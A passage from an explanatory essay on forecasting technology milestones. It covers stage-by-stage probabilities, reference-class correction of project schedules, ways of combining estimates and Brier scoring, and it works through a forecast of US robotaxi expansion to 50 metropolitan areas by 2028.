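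It helps to give that assumption its own number. Suppose the trend has an 80% chance of reaching the chosen level by the deadline. If it does, the general claim has a 40% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, 5%. The chance that the claim is true is then

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 33%

The 40% is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, and it is the one that tests in unseen settings and counts of rare failures should influence most.

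### Multiplying the remaining steps

A technology such as fusion is missing several parts, all of which have to work. If six parts remain and each has an 80% chance of working by the deadline, the chance that all six will work by then is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Multiplying the chances of each step works only if each figure assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, as *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures would have left him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so Silver should have given the later stages higher chances.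 Silver later conceded that his team had basically got the Republican race wrong, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

Steps in engineering can be linked in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that a fusion company is very capable, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or mediocre, in which case each has 65%. An outsider would rightly give any single step 80%. But the chance of all six is

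½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.65⁶ = 41%

instead of 26%. If the first five steps succeed, the company is probably the capable kind, and the sixth has a 91% chance.

A deadline can link the steps in the opposite direction. If the magnets arrive two years late, the engineers have two fewer years to test the wall. The magnets' success may have raised the chance that the wall works eventually, but the delay has lowered the chance that it works by 2035.

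Another error is to list only one route to success. Suppose three kinds of fusion machine each need six steps at 80%, which gives each a 26% chance. If they had nothing in common, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 60%. But all three may need some of the same things, such as a way to breed tritium. If they share three of the six steps, the chance falls to 45%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many routes can also mislead. Someone who adds enough routes and gives each a slightly generous chance can make almost anything look likely.

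*Multiple stage fallacy* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should multiply the probabilities of stages at all. He argues that people are reluctant to say 95% about anything, so a forecaster can make an event's probability as low as they like by splitting the event into more stages. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's stage-by-stage estimates about cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Kaufman replied, in a note added to *The multiple stage fallacy*, that each estimate already took the earlier stages into account.

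Yudkowsky is right about the temptation but wrong about the remedy, because multiplying the chances is valid when each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A forecaster can check the chance of the sixth step by imagining a newspaper from the year in which the first five have succeeded, and asking what odds they would then give the sixth. If the answer is 95%, they should multiply by 95%.

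### Correcting a planned date

The last step is often construction, for which the company has a schedule. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them, from dams to Olympic Games. A little under half came in on budget, only 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised, according to his co-author Dan Gardner (Mind Tools, *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023).

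The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* estimates that about one in ten very large projects finishes on schedule. It gives the same share for staying within budget and for delivering the promised benefits, and concludes that about one project in a thousand does all three. That repeats the error of treating linked events as independent. A late project has to pay its staff and lenders for longer, so projects that finish on time also tend to stay within budget.

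Planners can use such records to correct a planned date. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) describes three steps: choose a class of comparable finished projects, find how far each one missed its plan, and see where the new project would fall in that range. For the period from the decision to build until full commercial operation, the paper measures lateness as actual time divided by planned time.

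Suppose that a company plans to build a plant in five years, starting in 2027, and that ten comparable plants took the following multiples of their planned time (the numbers are invented):

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0

Two of the ten met their schedule, so the company has about a 20% chance of finishing by its own date of 2032. By 2035 the project will have had eight years, or 1.6 times the planned five. Seven of the ten finished within 1.6 times their planned time, so the chance of finishing by 2035 is about 70%.

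The choice of reference class matters here too. Hurley reports that researchers at Boston University examined 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found an average delay of almost two years. Nuclear plants had the most extreme delays, while solar farms and power lines often finished early. A first fusion plant will be large, complicated and unlike anything its builders have built, so nuclear plants are the closer match.

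Records of past projects seem likely to understate the risks of a new kind of machine. Ansar and colleagues say their dam figures, if anything, understate the risks, in reply to critics who say that past projects can't show the risk of one without precedent. A record of finished projects also leaves out abandoned ones, which have no completion date to compare with the plan. The 70% above is therefore the chance of finishing by 2035 if the company finishes at all. If one such project in five is abandoned, the overall chance of finishing by 2035 falls to 56%.

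### From first sale to wide use

Some claims are about a technology's first success and others are about its wide use, which can come decades later. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured this gap for 13 products. For power stations, they counted from the first commercial unit on the grid until a country had installed 20% of its eventual peak capacity.

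Of these cases, nuclear power in France is the most useful for judging fusion. The first commercial plant started in 1959, and capacity passed the 20% mark in 1980 and peaked in 1999. The first stage of growth therefore took 21 years, even though researchers often cite France as an example of a fast change of energy source. At the same pace, fusion could be in wide use somewhere by 2050 only if the first commercial plant opened by about 2029.

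Not every technology takes that long. Efficient gas-fired power stations went from first use to wide use in Britain between 1990 and 1995. But other countries had already been using them for two decades, and a European restriction on burning gas for electricity had just ended. A product that is mature when it reaches the market can spread much faster than one that engineers are still improving.

Gross and colleagues studied only technologies that succeeded, so their figures show how long success takes, not how likely it is. A first commercial fusion plant could open, for example, but fusion might still never reach 20% of any worthwhile level of deployment because solar power and batteries had become too cheap to compete with.

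### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose the base rate gives a claim a 12% chance, the trend gives it 50% and the remaining steps give it 20%. Before averaging, it is best to check that all three estimates are about the same event. Often the trend is about a first success in good conditions while the steps lead to a product on sale, and using the same definition for all three removes much of the disagreement.

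If the estimates still differ, a weighted average is a reasonable way to combine them. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the result is

0.2 × 12% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 33%

Some forecasters average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking a root, which gives 31% here. The two methods differ more when one estimate is extreme. A plain average of 1% and 50% is about 25%, while averaging the odds gives 9%. The lower figure makes sense only if whoever said 1% had a good reason to be so sure.

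The weights can rest partly on evidence, because some of the methods can be checked against what has already happened. Davidson chose starting weights by intuition and then adjusted them according to how well each version had predicted that AGI would not have arrived yet. Suppose two methods begin with equal weight, and the event hasn't happened. The chance that it would have happened by now was 80% under the first method and 10% under the second. The chance that it wouldn't have happened was therefore 20% under the first and 90% under the second, so the weights become 0.2/1.1 and 0.9/1.1, or 18% and 82%.

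The trend deserves more weight than the base rate when the measured quantity is close to what the claim describes, the record is long compared with the time left, and earlier extrapolations of the trend were about right. A claim about next year's score on an established benchmark meets all these conditions. For such a claim, the base rate of "no machine has ever done this" would be nearly useless. The forecasters who expected AI to be slow at mathematics would have done better to extrapolate the trend.

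A forecast of whether a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2036 has hardly any trend to extend, since no machine has produced net electricity. The steps and the record of late projects should get the most weight, with the base rate as a check on optimism. Claims about general AI fall between these cases. The scores have risen steadily, but the gap between the scores and the claim is large and nobody has measured it well. A forecaster who can't decide between two sets of weights should work out the answer with both. The choice hardly matters if the answer only moves from 25% to 35%, but a forecaster whose answer moves from 5% to 60% should report that range instead of a single number.

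### Scoring the forecast afterwards

A forecast of 33% can be scored, even though it can't be simply right or wrong. The score usually used is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

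| Claim | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi company opens in a new city by June | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| It passes a million rides a week by December | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| It carries passengers in snow by December | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.18 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so this imaginary forecaster did somewhat better than that, despite one bad miss.

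Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that something has a 30% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 30%. Saying 10% to sound decisive, or 50% to sound cautious, raises the expected score to 0.25.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Silver's 2% forecast scored 0.96, almost the worst possible score, but events with a 2% chance do happen one time in fifty. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell skill from luck. Forecasters also have to answer the same questions to be compared fairly, because anyone can get a low score by predicting events that are almost certain.

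A claim about 2036 can't be checked for ten years, which is too late to correct the method. A forecaster can check the methods sooner by writing down what each one implies for each of the next two years. If the trend implies that a robotaxi company will operate in 25 cities by next December and the list of remaining steps implies 18, the count that month will show which method deserves more weight.

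## A forecast worked from start to finish

The eight steps are easier to judge when they are all applied to one claim: "By 31 December 2028, members of the public can buy rides with nobody in the driver's seat in 50 of the 100 most populous US cities." The claim adapts Brooks's 2018 prediction that such services would not reach 50 cities before 2028. In January 2026, Brooks thought his prediction was safe because Waymo was in five cities and had promised to double that during the year, which would leave it needing to quintuple the number in 2027. Waymo tripled its January total instead of doubling it, and the claim here allows an extra year, so the forecast needs new figures.

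### Fixing the wording

"Cities" is the hardest word to define. Waymo counts metropolitan areas, and its Bay Area service runs from San Francisco to San Jose, which is also one of the 100 most populous cities. Counts of these areas also differ. When the Las Vegas service opened, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted it as the sixteenth area, while most reports counted fifteen in total.

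For this forecast, each metropolitan area counts once if it contains at least one of the 100 cities. Brooks counts in much the same way. The rule stops a company from gaining a "new city" by extending an existing zone a few miles. It also makes the claim harder to satisfy, because the 100 cities lie in only about 70 metropolitan areas.

A service can cover just part of a city and still count, because hardly any cover a whole city today. Waymo's Las Vegas zone covers 24 square miles, according to KTNV's *Autonomous taxi service Waymo begins service to Harry Reid International Airport*, and Tesla's Miami zone is mainly West Miami and a strip towards the suburb of Doral. But some minimum is necessary, or two cars on one street would count. Motional, a Hyundai joint venture, began driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December with about 24 vehicles, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional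 launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

A service still counts if it closes for a storm, but not if it closes for the winter. A service with a waiting list counts if anyone can join the list. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas list before it opened to everyone in August, and it would be odd to say that none of them were members of the public. A service only for staff and their friends doesn't count, which for now excludes the one that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs in Santa Monica.

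"Nobody in the driver's seat" has a loophole, since Tesla's first Austin taxis had an employee in the passenger seat. The full wording is therefore:

*In at least 50 metropolitan areas that contain one of the 100 most populous US cities, companies sell at least 1,000 rides to members of the public in December 2028, on at least 20 different days, with no employee in the car.*

The list of cities is based on the Census Bureau's latest estimates, and a judge, agreed on in advance, checks the companies' records. The wording doesn't limit remote help, so Brooks could still object that the cars aren't really driverless.

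### How many cities there are now

Waymo serves Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Denver, Houston, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego, the San Francisco Bay Area and Tampa. Tesla serves Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins deploying Cybercab robotaxis in Dallas*. Tesla's Bay Area cars still have drivers. Zoox is open to the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco. It did not get permission to charge for rides in its cars without steering wheels until July (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*), so its earlier free rides would not have counted as sales.

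The table shows how the count depends on the rule. The second and third rows are approximate because they depend on which suburbs make the list of 100 and where each zone ends.

| Rule | Count in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each metropolitan area counts once | 15 |
| Each of the 100 cities counts separately if a service enters it | About 19 |
| A service anywhere in an area counts for every one of the 100 cities there | About 36 |
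| Each area counts once, but only if there is no waiting list | 12 to 15 |
| Every company's cities are added together, including Motional's | 26 |

The second row gains San Jose, Fort Worth and three large suburbs of Phoenix, but loses Las Vegas, because most of the Strip lies outside the city's legal limits. The last row is the most misleading, because Tesla, Zoox and Motional add no metropolitan area that Waymo doesn't already serve. The four companies' expansion plans therefore shouldn't count as four separate routes to 50.

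Weather closures would matter a great deal under a stricter rule. Waymo's flood pauses in May were in Georgia and Texas, which had five of its eleven service areas at the time.

### Extending the trend in two ways

Waymo was in 3 areas at the start of 2025, 5 at the start of 2026 and 14 on 1 September 2026. The number of areas grew by a factor of 2.8 in those last eight months. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 50 in about ten more months, at the end of June 2027. If Waymo instead kept adding nine areas every eight months, it would reach 50 at the end of April 2029.

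Las Vegas opened on 14 September, and Waymo was still in 15 areas in early December, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Including this period without new areas makes both forecast dates later.

| Counts used | 50 areas at constant percentage growth | 50 areas at constant yearly additions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in January 2026 to 14 on 1 September | June 2027 | April 2029 |
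| 5 in January 2026 to 15 on 2 December | December 2027 | February 2030 |
| 3 in January 2025 to 15 on 2 December | May 2028 | July 2032 |

Three months with only one opening moved the first row's two dates by about five and ten months. Trends this short are easily changed by a few months of data, especially because Waymo opens cities in batches.

In every row, the deadline falls between the two dates. To reach 50 areas by the end of 2028, Waymo would have to open 35 more in just under 25 months. That is about 17 a year, roughly one and a half times the 2026 rate of about 11. Waymo would miss the target if it kept adding areas at the 2026 rate, but with constant percentage growth it would open about 35 in the next year alone.

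We can almost rule out the faster curve for 2027. Waymo took about a year to open Denver after announcing it, so if it were about to open 35 areas in a year, it should already be working in most of them. In October, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported that about a dozen more US cities were in preparation. The slower curve is probably too slow, because Waymo has far more money and cars than it had a year ago, and each new city seems to take less work.

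### What could change the pace

Waymo's announcements have been a good guide so far. Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*, written when the service was in five cities, lists 11 more US cities the company had announced. Nine of them have since opened, and so has Tampa, which wasn't on the list. If the next dozen all open, the count reaches 27. Tesla has also announced Jacksonville, which might make 28. The other 22 would have to come from places no company has publicly named.

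Of the cities on the January list, only Detroit and Washington, DC haven't opened. Detroit has hard winters, and Washington hasn't settled whether driverless taxis are legal.

Vehicles look like the smallest problem. Waymo plans to go from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Opening 35 areas with 100 cars each would take only 3,500. Waymo is about to miss its target of a million weekly rides and may well miss its fleet target too, but it would probably still have enough cars. Trained staff and depots are harder to add in large numbers, and launches planned in London, Tokyo, Madrid and Toronto will compete for them.

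Snow is a bigger obstacle. Perhaps 25 of the areas still without a service get little snow. Even if companies opened in all of them, the total would be about 40, so the claim requires roughly ten snowy areas besides Denver. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) described the company's work on snow as an extension of what it had done for rain, fog and sandstorms. A year later Waymo was still testing. Its cars began driving in downtown Detroit with nobody on board in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026), so this winter will be the nearest thing to an unseen-setting test. The 20-day rule makes the obstacle smaller, since a service could stop for every heavy snowfall in December and still qualify in most cities.

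The law limits where companies can open the remaining areas. Waymo's 15 areas are in only eight states, and those states contain perhaps 15 more areas on the list, so about 20 of the 50 would have to be in places where nobody sells driverless rides today. Some of these places are receptive, but New York's traffic law has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and Washington's council only began discussing legalisation in April, after years of delay, according to *Robotaxi Service Expansion*. The same article reports that a proposal in Minneapolis to require a human monitor in every car has run into difficulty, which helps the companies. They have about 70 areas to choose from, so they could still reach 50 if a few states kept them out, but not if a dozen of the larger ones did.

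### The chance of a shutdown

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped its service nationwide. General Motors closed the business in December 2024. Brooks says Cruise had not been entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, and this probably did as much damage as the crash.

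That is one shutdown in about ten company-years of driverless taxi service in the United States, which suggests a chance of roughly 20% over two years for any one company. Waymo's chance should be lower because it has a much better safety record, and because California's freeway ban left the rest of its service running. A suspension in 2027 might also end before the deadline. Overall, a 10% chance of a shutdown that makes the claim false is reasonable.

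It shouldn't be much lower than that, because a larger fleet has more crashes even if each car is as safe as before. At the mileage per car that Waymo reported in February, 20,000 cars would drive about 1.4 billion miles a year. At Waymo's past rate of about 3 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, they would have about 15 a year. Most might be somebody else's fault, as the first collision in the Cruise case was, but the company would have to handle each one well.

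The other companies would be only a partial replacement. If Waymo stopped tomorrow, the count would fall from 15 areas to 9.

### The probability

The main uncertainty is how quickly companies will open new areas. The chances below are judgements based on the two curves and the obstacles above, and they assume no shutdown.

| Average openings a year until the deadline | Chance of that pace | Chance of 50 areas at that pace |
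|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | 55% | Almost none |
| 12 to 20 | 30% | 25% |
| More than 20 | 15% | 80% |

The last figure is below 100% because some of the new services might be too small or close too often in December to qualify. Adding the rows and allowing for a shutdown gives

0.9 × (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 18%

Giving the fastest pace a 30% chance, and lowering the slowest pace's chance to match, gives a forecast of 28%. Giving the fastest pace 5% and the middle pace 25% gives 9%. A fair range is therefore 10% to 30%.

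The record of past forecasts supports a figure in that range. Executives' dates for driverless cars have nearly always been too early, but Waymo has kept its promises about cities. That would be a good reason for optimism if Waymo had promised 50, but in February its co-chief executive spoke of laying the groundwork for "20+ cities", according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). If the company had expected to reach 50 within three years, it would have had good reason to tell investors.

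The wording matters more than any of these adjustments. If each of the 100 cities counts separately, the total today is about 19. At this year's pace, another 23 areas would open, bringing the total to at least 42. The areas already open also contain about 17 large cities that no service has entered, and adding eight of those would be enough to reach 50. Expansion within open areas won't automatically add them all, since none of the new places named in Waymo's October expansion, such as Torrance and Campbell, is among the 100. Still, the chance on this reading is about 45%. Meeting Brooks's own deadline, the end of 2027, would take 35 new areas in 13 months, which has about a 1% chance of happening.

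### What to watch in 2027

The count will be the best evidence. Adding the same number of areas each year would bring it to about 27 by the end of 2027, while a steady path to 50 would require about 33 by then. A count of 33 or more should raise the forecast to around 50%, and a count of 27 or fewer should lower it to below 5%.

Announcements give an earlier signal. If a new city still takes about a year to open, nearly every area that will count in December 2028 has to be open or in preparation by December 2027. If fewer than 40 are open or in preparation by then, the claim is very unlikely to come true, even if many of them are already open.

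This winter's results should arrive first. If the Denver service runs on most snowy days and Detroit opens to the public before spring, the forecast should rise to perhaps 25%. If Denver closes for weeks at a time, it should fall to about 10%, because the companies would hesitate to open in other cold cities. New laws in Washington or New York would each add a few points, and so would a Tesla launch in a large city that Waymo doesn't serve, because the two companies would no longer be duplicating each other's work.

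A serious crash should lower the forecast only a little until it is clear how regulators respond. A nationwide suspension of Waymo lasting more than three months should lower the forecast to about 3%, since the company would lose time and some cities' goodwill.

### "Anywhere a person may legally drive"

Now suppose the claim is that, by the same date, a member of the public can buy a driverless ride between any two places in the United States where a person may legally drive. The evidence is the same, but the chance falls below 1%. Companies can reach 50 areas by choosing the easiest 50 of about 70, serving the easiest part of each and closing in bad weather, whereas one mountain road or one unwilling state would make the "anywhere" claim false. The trend in city openings is also almost irrelevant here, because serving a hundredth city on surface streets wouldn't show that the cars can handle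 a freeway construction zone or an unploughed road in Montana. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 areas before suspending them everywhere. Tesla's Austin zone, the largest in the country, covers 690 square miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026), or about one five-thousandth of the land in the United States. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* reports that even the driverless mode Tesla hopes to offer private owners in 2027 would work only inside its taxi zones. No company has announced a plan to serve the whole country by 2028, and doing so would require a technical breakthrough, new laws in many states and a nationwide launch within 25 months.
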